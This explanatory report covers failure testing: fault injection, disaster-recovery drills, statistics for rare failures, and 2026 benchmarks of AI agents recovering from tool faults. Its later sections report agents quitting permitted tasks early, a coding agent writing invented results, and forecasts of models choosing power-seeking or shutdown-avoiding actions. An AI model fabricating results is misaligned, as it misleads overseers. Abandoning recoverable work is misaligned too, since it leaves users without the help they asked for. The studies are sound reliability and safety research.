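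In *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing*, Alvaro and Tymon argue that testers need not imitate every possible cause of failure, because a fault reaches a calling program only as an error, a corrupted answer or a delay. They think ordinary tests can deal with errors and corrupted answers, and conjecture that injecting delays alone would address most of the remaining bugs. The missing servers are a reason for caution, since the callers' response to one kind of failure did not predict their response to another.

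### Reasoning backwards from a good outcome

A system with 100 possible faults has 4,950 pairs of faults and about 10^30 combinations in all. Engineers usually choose which combinations to test at random or by expert judgement. *Lineage-driven Fault Injection* (Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein, 2015) describes a way to calculate which ones are worth trying. The method starts with a successful run and uses its lineage, the record of the data and messages that produced the result, to work out which faults could have prevented that result.

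Suppose a client program sends an order to two servers, A and B, and the write succeeds if a working server holds the order at the end. The tester assumes that at most one server crashes and that the network loses messages only during the first few seconds.

1. The program runs without faults, and both servers store the order.
2. The tool works backwards. A holds the order because the message to A arrived and A kept running. The same is true of B.
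3. To prevent the good outcome, faults have to remove both explanations: (message to A lost or A crashes) and (message to B lost or B crashes).
4. A solver finds the combinations that do this within the tester's limits. Both messages can be lost, or one message can be lost while the other server crashes.
5. The tool runs the program again with each combination.

If the client sends each message only once, losing both messages loses the order. The programmer might fix this by making the client resend until either server confirms. The order now survives the loss of both first messages, and the tool adds the resent messages to its explanations. But the network can still lose the message to A while B receives its copy and confirms. The client then stops resending, B crashes, and the order is lost. To prevent this, the client has to keep resending to each server until that server confirms. No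 combination of faults within the tester's limits can then lose the order, so the search ends. All three versions would have passed tests that injected one fault at a time.

Alvaro, Rosen and Hellerstein's tool, Molly, found critical bugs in 7 of 14 programs designed to tolerate faults, often with a tenth of the runs that random injection needed. For the other seven, it showed that no allowed combination of faults could cause a failure within a run of a set length. This guarantee depends on the tester's assumptions. For example, one well-known broadcast protocol is correct if computers can crash but messages always arrive, but Molly made it fail by dropping a message.

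Molly works only on programs in a research language, so Alvaro, Andrus and colleagues (2016) adapted the method to Netflix's existing software in *Automating Failure Testing Research at Internet Scale*. They used records of which services helped answer each viewer's request. If an injected fault did no visible harm, the new record showed which fallback had taken over, and the tool included that fallback in later calculations. Some faults also disabled error reporting, so the team treated missing reports as failures.

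The team tested the request that loads Netflix's opening screen, which has about 2^100 possible combinations of faults. According to the tool's model, just under 200 experiments covered these combinations. The experiments revealed 11 new critical failures that could stop people from watching, several of which needed more than one fault. The records list the services involved but not the individual pieces of data, so the model is coarser than Molly's and the coverage is weaker than Molly's guarantee.

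### Google's disaster-recovery exercises

Even when the software works, a recovery can fail because nobody can authorise it or find the instructions. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, started DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing) in 2006, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*. Krishnan's *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012) describes it as an annual exercise lasting several days, in which organisers break live systems and keep key experts and managers from helping.

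One exercise simulated an earthquake near Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. The organisers shut down a nearby data centre, and some teams moved their services to their own desktop computers. The organisers then disconnected the headquarters too, so these improvised failovers stopped working. The data-centre outage had also disrupted the login systems and locked most teams out of their computers.

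Offices elsewhere had to take over emergency duty, but the system for redirecting alerts to them was down. A system for tracking approvals switched over successfully, but the only people who could give approvals or appoint substitutes were in Mountain View.

Google also had a written plan for emergency communication. In the first exercise, only one person found it and joined the right conference call. In the next, more than 100 people found it, but the call could hold only 40. During a simulated power cut, a data centre needed diesel for its generators. The staff didn't know where to find the emergency spending procedure, so an employee offered to put the six-figure cost on a personal credit card.

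A software test would have found few of these problems. Krishnan recommends testing simple failovers continuously and reserving the large exercise for testing connections between teams and systems. Every test needs a plan for reversing it, and a central team monitors all tests in progress. Engineers may exempt a service they already know can't survive a test, but that service counts as having failed.

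The exercises occupy hundreds of people and have caused accidental outages and lost revenue. Krishnan considers them worthwhile because they let the company find and fix weaknesses before a real disaster. If an exercise does cause an outage, the people needed to contain it are already available.

### Cloudflare after its two outages

Cloudflare's outages of 18 November and 5 December 2025 each began with a configuration change that reached its whole network within seconds. *Code Orange* (2025) set out Cloudflare's repair programme, "Code Orange: Fail Small", and by spring 2026 the company had reported the work finished.

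Teams whose products handle customer traffic now release configuration changes in stages. A new system, Snapstone, sends each change to a small part of the network and automatically reverses it if monitoring detects a problem. In December, disabling the firewall rule triggered the latent defect, so a staged release would probably have exposed it while few customers were affected. Staging is less effective against a defect like the one in Google's quota check, which was not triggered during the release. It also delays urgent protection against attackers.

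Cloudflare also reviewed what its products do when they receive bad data. Where possible, they now keep using the last configuration that worked, which the company calls failing stale. If no such configuration is available, the product either fails open, letting traffic through without its usual processing, or fails closed and blocks it. The right choice depends on the product. Failing open keeps a website available when bot detection breaks, but could admit intruders when a login check breaks.

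During the outages, Cloudflare staff struggled to reach the tools they needed because the company's own security products protect those tools. Only a handful of people could use the "break glass" procedures, which grant extra access in an emergency. The company has since built backup ways into 18 key services and practised using them, first in small teams and then in a drill with more than 200 people on 7 April 2026. Wider emergency access also gives attackers more possible ways in, so these routes need security tests as well as drills.

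To avoid repeating past mistakes, Cloudflare wrote a set of mandatory programming rules called the Codex. AI reviewers check every code change against the rules and send possible violations to people for review. One rule restricts "unwrap", a command in the Rust language that stops the program if an expected value is missing. The November outage involved a Rust program that used this command, although Rust would have prevented the December error.

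Cloudflare says the completed work would have prevented both outages. This is plausible, because the company designed the changes around them, but those two outages are poor evidence of how it will cope with a different failure.

### How strong the evidence is

Because Netflix randomly assigns viewers in its experiments, the results are good evidence about the effect of a particular fault. Showing that chaos engineering reduces a company's outages is much harder, because the companies that publish their experience chose to adopt the practice, often improved their monitoring at the same time, and have little reason to write about a programme they abandoned.

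Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2024) reviewed 96 academic and industry sources in a paper also called *Chaos Engineering*. The benefits they list, such as less downtime, are themes from those sources rather than measured effects. Fossati, Di Penta and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 pieces by practitioners in *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!*, 32 of them from companies that sell products. Only 16 of the 50 treated experiments in live systems as a key part of the method, and because of the risk, several recommended using a realistic test copy instead.

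Cheaper tests can also find some of these defects. Meiklejohn's tool, Filibuster, repeats a program's existing tests while making the services it depends on fail in different ways. It found every bug in a set of sample applications, though Meiklejohn built both the tool and the applications. Engineers can use such tests to find and remove the obvious defects first, so that live experiments put customers at risk only to learn what tests on a copy of the system can't show.

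### Drilling the database migration

The company could test the migration's trigger live by giving the agent a false row count before it switches the website to the new server. Customers would still be using the old server, so stopping would only delay the migration. However, the approved plan also requires the agent to restore the snapshot, which would erase recent orders. Before the drill, engineers would have to remove the agent's permission to overwrite the live database and direct the restore to a spare server. Telling the agent not to overwrite the database would not be enough because, as Jarmak (2026) points out in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a warning in the prompt does not remove any of an agent's capabilities.

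Drilling the staff alert in the live system is also safe. The organizers could send it at night and bar the engineer who knows the procedure best from helping.

If the company keeps the old server up to date as a failover, it could practise switching back to it during a quiet hour. Staff might use completed orders per minute as the steady-state measure and end the drill if it fell below a set limit. Engineers should first rehearse on a copy and confirm that both servers hold the same orders. Trying the switch on 1% of customers would be harder than at Netflix, because each server would receive new orders that the other needed.

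The full restore and any drill that deletes data or fills the snapshot disk should run on a copy of the database. Simulated orders should arrive throughout the restore so that the test shows which ones it loses. The copy needs its own passwords and storage, or a mistake in the drill could reach the real database and its backups.

Engineers should also stop the agent at different points while it works on the copy. The most revealing point may be just after it has switched the website over but before it has recorded the switch. A replacement agent might then conclude that the migration never finished and restore the old snapshot, overwriting new orders.

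## Measuring how often a rare path fails

A database restore can pass 30 drills in a row on a copy of the database and still be unreliable. If it fails on 1 demand in 20, it has a 21% chance of passing all 30.

### The rule of three

If a path fails with probability *p* on each independent demand, the chance of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

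(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the rule of three. After 30 clean drills, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting a series of operations with no deaths or complications. After 100 operations without a certain complication, the upper bound on its rate is 3%.

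Showing that a path fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At two real demands a year, that would take 15,000 years. One failure in *n* trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 4.7/*n*, so engineers would then need about 47,000 trials in total.

The trials also have to be independent. If engineers run 300 different situations 100 times each, and each situation always gives the same result, the 30,000 runs count as only 300 trials and give a bound of 1%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) analyses reliability claims when one failure makes the next more or less likely.

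### The case against testing for very high reliability

The target in civil aviation is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This is reasonable, since even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But two papers from 1993 argued that nobody can show by testing that a system meets the target.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Testers would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000. Fixing bugs during the test doesn't help enough. In one experimental program, each fix cut the failure rate roughly fourfold. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach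 the target, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a model for predicting software's reliability from its failure-free record alone. Under this model, software that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing has a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving another *t* hours. After 1,000 failure-free hours, it has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million.

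Many software contingency paths are easier to measure because they run rarely in service but can run quickly on a test machine. Butler and Finelli noted that a program that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test, would fail after an average of only 16 days of testing at the same target. They set this case aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second. If restoring a small test database takes a minute, ten machines can do 30,000 restores in about two days.

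Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the simulation and the program that marks each result as a pass or a failure are correct. They also rejected the fixed limits that others had attributed to them, such as 1 failure in 10,000 demands, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

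### Adding prior evidence, diversity or proof

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and a prior states that knowledge as probabilities. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that few assessors can give a complete prior, but many can defend a partial one, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some figure. Conservative Bayesian inference takes every complete prior that fits the partial one, updates each with the test results, and reports the worst answer. As the assessor specifies more of the prior, this answer approaches the result of an ordinary Bayesian calculation, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

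Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that the restore fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000, and wants to be 95% sure that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case, the 80% sits exactly at 1 in 100,000 and the other 20% sits just above 1 in 10,000. After *n* clean trials, the confidence is

0.8e^(−*n*/100,000) / (0.8e^(−*n*/100,000) + 0.2e^(−*n*/10,000))

This reaches 95% at about 17,300 trials. The prior evidence greatly reduces the testing needed, but the result is only as reliable as the 80% figure.

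*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues against deliberate pessimism because it can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a company that compared two restore methods by their upper bounds would choose the one with more tests, even if its engineers had good reason to think the other was safer.

Another approach is to build two different versions and hope that they rarely fail together. If each version fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 in a million. However, Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Programmers tend to find the same inputs hard. Testing for independence also takes too long. If joint failures occur once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test will probably not produce one.

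Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to multiply safely. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear plant in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code and was required to fail on no more than 1 demand in 1,000. The second is hard-wired and simple enough that it may have no design faults at all. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that it does have one, the pair fails on at most 1 demand in 100,000:

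1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000

Multiplication is valid here because the second number is the chance that the simple system contains a fault, not a failure rate, and that chance doesn't depend on which demand arrives. The 1 in 100 is hard to justify. Proof can help, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. For example, a proof of the migration's row-count check would not cover garbled phone numbers.

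### Making rare failures happen more often

In a simulation, engineers can also make failures more likely and then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose a restore fails if the network loses four messages in a row, and each message has an independent 1 in 10 chance of being lost. The failure probability is 0.1^4, or 1 in 10,000, so it would take about a million ordinary runs to see 100 failures.

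**Importance sampling** makes the failure more likely and gives each failure less weight. If the simulated network loses half of all messages, 1 run in 16 fails. Each failed run is (0.1/0.5)^4 = 0.0016 times as likely on the real network, so it counts as 0.0016 of a failure. In 1,600 runs the engineers would see about 100 failures, and the estimate would be

100 × 0.0016 / 1,600 = 0.0001

**Multilevel splitting** estimates the probability of the failure in stages. The engineers start 1,000 runs, and about 100 lose the first message. They copy each of those ten times and continue from there. About 100 of the new 1,000 lose the second message, and the engineers repeat the process through the fourth. Multiplying the four shares gives an estimated failure probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, after about 4,000 partial runs.

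Both methods can miss a failure that the engineers did not anticipate. Suppose the restore also fails when the disk is full, which happens in 1 run in 5,000. The true failure rate is then about 3 in 10,000. But there is a 73% chance that the disk is never full in 1,600 runs with extra message loss, and the estimate will then be about a third of the true rate. Splitting discards any run in which the first message arrives, including most of those in which the disk would have been full later.

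Importance sampling also relies on knowing the real probabilities. If the network actually loses 1 message in 5, the failure rate is 16 times higher than the estimate. With splitting, most of the final runs may be copies of a few early ones, so 1,000 runs can contain much less information than they seem to.

### Forecasting rare language-model behaviour

A language model may behave well in thousands of tests and badly once in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict such behaviour before it appears. Their method has four steps:

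1. Collect a sample of queries, between 100 and 1,000 in most of the experiments.
2. For each query, measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a refusal almost every time may still have a probability of 1 in 10,000.
3. Convert each probability *p* to a score, −log(−log *p*), and take the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of maximums, says that the tails of many distributions approach one of three shapes. For one of these, the Gumbel, plotting the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it gives nearly a straight line.
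4. Fit the line to the ten points and extend it to the number of queries expected in real use.

An invented example shows how the extrapolation works. On a straight line, the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor for each tenfold increase in queries. Here it halves:

| Number of queries | Highest probability expected for any query | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10^−6, or 1 in a million | Measured |
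| 1,000 | 10^−3, or 1 in 1,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 10^−1.5, or 3% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 10^−0.75, or 18% | Forecast |

The developer would never have seen a query with even a 1% chance of producing the behaviour, but would expect some in real use.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. They forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

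However, the average error across all these forecasts was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If the 72% describes the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from only ten points depend heavily on which queries are in the sample.

The team also asked a model multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under many different system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to the model). The forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad action was off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 where no test prompt had raised that probability above 0.5. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model's answer to a multiple-choice question may also differ from what it does as an agent.

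### What two papers from 2026 correct

Measuring a tiny probability by asking a model the same question thousands of times takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues therefore mostly measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating many answers. This measurement excludes every other wording of the same information.

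*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to estimate how often a language model gives answers that a second model classifies as harmful. The method alters the first model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weights each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000.

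Testing each query only once can greatly underestimate how many queries can lead to a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when it always picked the most likely next word. Sampling 10,000 answers per query produced at least one harmful answer for 74% of the queries.

Small changes in wording mattered too. The team had another model rewrite each query 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one query to Phi-4, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in a million to 19%. A migration agent might be similarly sensitive to the wording of an error message, so thousands of trials with one message would be weak evidence about another.

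Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk among queries they had held back. But they split the rewritten queries at random, so nearly every held-back query had close paraphrases in the test set. Their method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small models answering single questions.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) corrects how researchers score estimates of rare-event probabilities. Some methods search for rare triggers and report a probability of zero when they find none. Earlier scoring rules give an estimate of zero an infinite or undefined penalty. Researchers avoided this by adjusting the estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. The new score stays finite at zero and lets users choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

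The best method for estimating a rare failure's probability can depend on whether underestimates are penalized more than overestimates. Suppose the true probability is 1 in a million. Estimates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million are both wrong by a factor of ten, but the second could lead a company to approve an unsafe branch. In tests on very small language models, a form of multilevel splitting usually did best when both errors were penalized equally. An older method did better when underestimates were penalized more, because it tended to overestimate.

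The reference probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events. Earlier researchers estimated them from about 4.3 billion random inputs, so an event with a probability of 1 in a billion would have appeared about four times. The splitting method may also find internal states that no real text can produce.

### When real demands differ from the tests

All these methods assume that test conditions resemble real use. The rule of three treats the trials as a random sample of demands, and Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the queries in use differ from those in the test. The assumption is often reasonable for a chatbot, whose developer can sample last month's conversations. But if a company has had no recent failed migrations to sample, its engineers have to imagine them, and they may leave out conditions that would be present in a real one.

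Suppose the simulator can't reproduce 1% of real demands, and the restore might fail in all of them. After 30,000 simulated trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.01%, rather than 0.01%. As with valve tests, running more of the same trials can't reduce that 1%.

The company can estimate the share of real demands that its simulator misses only by checking the simulator against demands that have occurred. If there have been 20 in ten years and the simulator covers all of them, the upper bound on the missing share is still about 14%.

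*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a developer of driverless cars deploys in stages and uses safe operation at each stage to justify the next. Cars build up experience much faster than a path with two demands a year. Pooling records would help, because a thousand companies with similar restore procedures would have 2,000 real demands a year between them, enough to bring the upper bound down to 0.15% if none failed. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini called for this kind of shared evidence and for ways to overcome the commercial incentives to keep it secret.

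## Learned policies in the failure states they rarely see

A simulator may leave out some conditions of a real failed migration, and so may an AI agent's training data. An agent chooses its actions with a learned policy, a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. If nearly all of that data shows work going well, the policy has had little training on the situations that trigger a contingency path.

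### How small mistakes compound

In imitation learning, a policy learns by copying an expert. For example, a program might learn to steer a car in a racing game from recordings of a good player. The player seldom leaves the track, so the recordings contain thousands of bends but hardly any examples of getting back from the grass. If a small mistake takes the car off the track, the program has little to copy. The program is then more likely to make another mistake, which may take the car further from the situations in the recordings.

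Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how costly this can be. Let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each step cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). Let ε be the average chance that the policy departs from the expert's choice in the situations the expert meets. The policy's expected total cost can then exceed the expert's by as much as

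ε*T*²

With ε = 0.001 and *T* = 100, that is 10. So a policy that matches the expert 99.9% of the time on the recordings can lose the equivalent of 10 steps out of 100 when it drives by itself. If mistakes did not compound, it would lose only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1 steps.

The worst case can occur. Because ε is an average over the whole task, all the mistakes may fall on the first step. The policy then gets that step wrong with probability 0.1, and if the car never returns to the track, it is off the track for all 100 steps. The expected number of steps off the track is therefore 0.1 × 100 = 10. If the risk is instead 1 in 1,000 at every step, and the car still never returns, the expected number is about 4.9.

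The remedy is to correct the learner in situations it has reached by itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their method DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Record the expert and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record every situation it gets into. The expert may take some of the turns in the early rounds.
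3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and return to step 2.
5. After enough rounds, keep the policy that performs best in a separate check.

The extra cost is now at most *u*ε*T*, where ε is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In the example, the limit is 0.1 if an expert can undo any mistake at a cost of 1, and 0.5 if recovery costs 5.

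Even an expert can't recover from some mistakes. If one wrong command deletes the only copy of a database, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit is again 10, no better than for plain imitation. Practicing recovery helps only when recovery is possible, so protection against other mistakes has to come from preventing the action.

DAgger exposes the policy to the results of its own mistakes, but seldom to rare faults that arise elsewhere, such as a full disk. Trainers have to inject such faults if they want the policy to encounter them.

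The formulas do not apply directly to agents built on language models, because these agents usually also train on their own attempts, including their mistakes. But Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bench2Robust* that this training typically takes place in controlled environments where the tools work. In 2026, several research teams tested what happens when the tools fail.

### Recovery measured apart from ordinary skill

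Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, ran each task twice from the same starting point, once normally and once with a fault, to separate failures caused by the fault from failures that would have happened anyway. In the main experiment, the fault was a lost confirmation, meaning that a server carried out the agent's request but its reply never arrived. An agent that then repeats a payment charges the customer twice.

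Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, completed 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. When a normal run succeeded, the matching run with a fault succeeded only 46.7% of the time. Two newer commercial models did worse with software that simply repeated failed calls. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 81% of normal runs but recovered from faults in 21% of the cases it could otherwise complete. GLM-5.2 completed 77% and recovered in 22%. These figures reflect both the model and the retry rule, so they do not measure the model's judgement alone.

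The moment of the fault made a large difference. On four tasks, one of which was a change to a database's structure, the two commercial models recovered at these rates:

| When the fault occurred | Repeat the failed call | Check the outcome before repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change began | 77% | 77% |
| Partway through the change | 0% | 26% |
| After the change, before the confirmation | 43% | 75% |

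Checking first helped when the change had already happened, because the agent could see that it had, but helped much less when the change was half finished. All the successes in that row came from one task, in which the agent found that a new service was already running and only had to redirect traffic to it. In the database task, the agent could see that something was wrong but had no suitable way to repair it.

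### Errors that arrive without an error message

A tool can also return a wrong answer that looks normal. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks, each run once without a fault and once with each of four kinds of fault, for 2,000 cases in all. Some faults produce an error message, and others produce a plausible but false result, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some go away on a second attempt, and others are permanent.

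Nine models took the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of them without faults, completing 77% of tasks. Its success with faults depended heavily on the type, and on whether the prompt warned that tools might fail and explained what to do:

| Fault | Success with the ordinary prompt | Success with the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Error message, temporary | 49% | 76% |
| Error message, permanent | 27% | 40% |
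| False result, temporary | 6% | 28% |
| False result, permanent | 6% | 25% |

Even with the warning, the recovery rate across the nine models was 37 percentage points lower for false results than for error messages. Zhu and colleagues also compared six open models of different sizes. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in ordinary task success but only 4.9 points in recovery. This is weak evidence of a trend, because there were only six models and they came from different developers, so they differed in much more than size.

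### Retrying, switching and stopping

An agent can't always finish a task after a fault, and it can do damage if it keeps trying. Chen and colleagues therefore controlled which response could work. In some cases a retry was enough, in others the agent had to switch to an equivalent tool, and in the rest nothing could work, so it should have stopped and asked for help.

In a test of seven models on ten sets of tasks, faults lowered success in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 points. The scores covered the cases that the agent could still complete. In this deliberately harsh test, each tool call had a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to a limit of five random faults per task.

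Other agents give up too soon after an error. *ComplexMCP*, by Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), tests agents on 47 tasks in simulated office, shopping and finance software with more than 300 tools, some of which fail at random. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, completed 55.3% of the tasks, compared with 93.6% for three human volunteers. GPT-5.1 completed 19.1%. It often treated a temporary error as final and gave up, which Li and colleagues call "strategic defeatism". It averaged fewer than three valid tool calls per task, compared with ten for the volunteers.

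GPT-5.1 made the fewest unwanted changes of any model, no doubt partly because it gave up and did so little. Stopping early is a nuisance when booking a flight, but it may be a less harmful mistake than going ahead when a command would overwrite a live database.

In the same tests, agents tended to assume a clean start. When asked to buy an item, they often went straight to the checkout without looking in the basket, so they also bought whatever an earlier session had left there.

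Whether an agent retries or stops can even depend on where the error message appears. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, studied 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For errors that no retry could fix, they added a note that described the failure and told the model to stop and inform the user. They then varied only how the note reached the model. Llama-3.3-70B responded as follows:

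| What the model received | Correctly stopped |
|---|---|
| The original error message, with no note | 95% |
| The note, with the failed call deleted from the conversation | 2% |
| The same note in a new user message, with the failed call kept | 100% |

Most other models were far less sensitive. Without Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference between the two ways of delivering the note almost vanished. A developer who removes failed calls from the conversation to save space could still break a working stop response without changing the instructions.

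Woo and colleagues also built software that recognises errors and adds the note automatically. On ToolMaze's reported errors, it raised success by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones, although its rules supplied the correct guidance for only 30% of the errors. It made no measurable difference on another benchmark, which scored the final result of longer tasks.

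A small trial with a coding agent is more worrying. The agent should have reported the problem when a data service refused access, but without the added note it wrote a file of invented results in 33% of runs with one Qwen model and 50% with another. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs and invented nothing. The percentages are rough because each model had only six tasks.

### Recovery advice that made agents give up

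Gupta (2026), in *AgentFaultBench*, tested whether telling an agent how to recover helps and found that it can do harm.

The agents worked in an isolated copy of GitLab's software. Each had to read some files, check the existing issues (reports of problems), create one new issue, write a report and verify the result. The prompt supplied the exact text to write, so the test measured whether the agent carried out the steps and not how well it wrote. The runs took place under six conditions:

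- no fault;
- a one-second wait before the agent could create an issue;
- a five-second wait before it could make certain changes;
- a false message saying that the result had been verified;
- a server error on each of the first three attempts to change anything;
- a loss of permission partway through, which made the task impossible to finish.

If an agent tried to finish with steps outstanding, it received one of two messages. The neutral message offered it one more turn. The advice message listed the unfinished steps, explained when to retry, and ended with "If any required step remains blocked, report incomplete." Comparing the two helps separate the effect of the advice from that of the extra turn, which can help by itself.

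Each model had 216 matched pairs of runs, in which everything but the message was the same:

| Model | Pairs won by advice | Pairs lost | Change in success (points) | Range allowing for missing results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 20 | −8.33 | No missing results |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 8 | 8 | 0.00 | −3.24 to +1.39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 1 | +1.06 | −4.63 to +11.11 |

All 20 of GPT-4o mini's losses involved the one-second or five-second wait. In each, the agent received the advice and still had all its tools, but made no further calls and reported that the rate limit had stopped it. The last sentence of the advice may have caused this by making a short delay sound like a reason to stop. Gupta could not separate that sentence's effect from that of the rest of the message.

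The result for GPT-4o mini is fairly strong if the nine tasks are treated as independent (*p* = 0.016). But the tasks came in three groups of similar tasks. If only the groups are independent, *p* rises to 0.25, and chance could reasonably explain the direction of the result. The transcripts are better evidence because they show agents stopping when they only had to wait.

Advice also made a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, do worse. In a separate experiment, the model did better with advice in none of 215 pairs and worse in 17, a fall of 7.9 points. All 17 losses followed the series of server errors.

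Gupta later revised the policy so that the agent also received records of what the system had actually done and advice on the next step. With the revised policy, GPT-4o mini reached the correct final state in 82 of 96 runs, compared with 72 with a neutral message. On six related tasks that were new to the policy, it did so in 161 of 192 runs, compared with 142 with the neutral message, a gain of about 10 percentage points. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 could not improve because they already completed every recoverable case with a known result.

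Some of the later improvement came from the information in the advice rather than its wording. In certain cases, the system had received a confirmation that was deliberately hidden from the agent, and the advice then disclosed what had happened. A company whose software never received the confirmation could not give its agent this help.

### How far the results apply to current models

Most of the models in these tests now have successors. ComplexMCP used models from 2024 and 2025, so its account of GPT-5.1 giving up is weak evidence about OpenAI's present models. AgentFaultBench's main comparison used model versions from July 2024 and April 2025. *When Tools Fail* tested more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they also have successors. Bench2Robust's training experiments used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

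GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 scored perfectly on the recoverable GitLab cases, which suggests that strong models now handle simple, clearly reported faults well. The scores are not evidence that they handle false results or half-finished changes in a large system equally well, and unhelpful advice still hurt GPT-6.1 Sol's performance despite its general strength. The low success rates should therefore not be used as estimates for a current agent, but the kinds of failure are still worth testing for.

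### Training, timely lessons and fixed code

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks with injected faults. They also wrote recovery notes for the prompt, listing alternative tools, retry rules, and estimates of how often recovery from each error had worked. On 402 tasks held back from training, the untrained model succeeded 20.1% of the time when tools failed. Training alone raised this to 26.4%, the notes alone to 36.9%, and both together to 40.8%. Without injected faults, the success rate stayed at about 64%.

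The estimates in the notes were updated after every task with the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded, which a company may not have. In a separate comparison, notes with fixed estimates still produced most of the gain. Training without the notes transferred only weakly to other work, adding 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on another benchmark. The training also did not reward the model for correctly stopping when nothing could work, so it provides no evidence that a model can learn to do this from injected faults.

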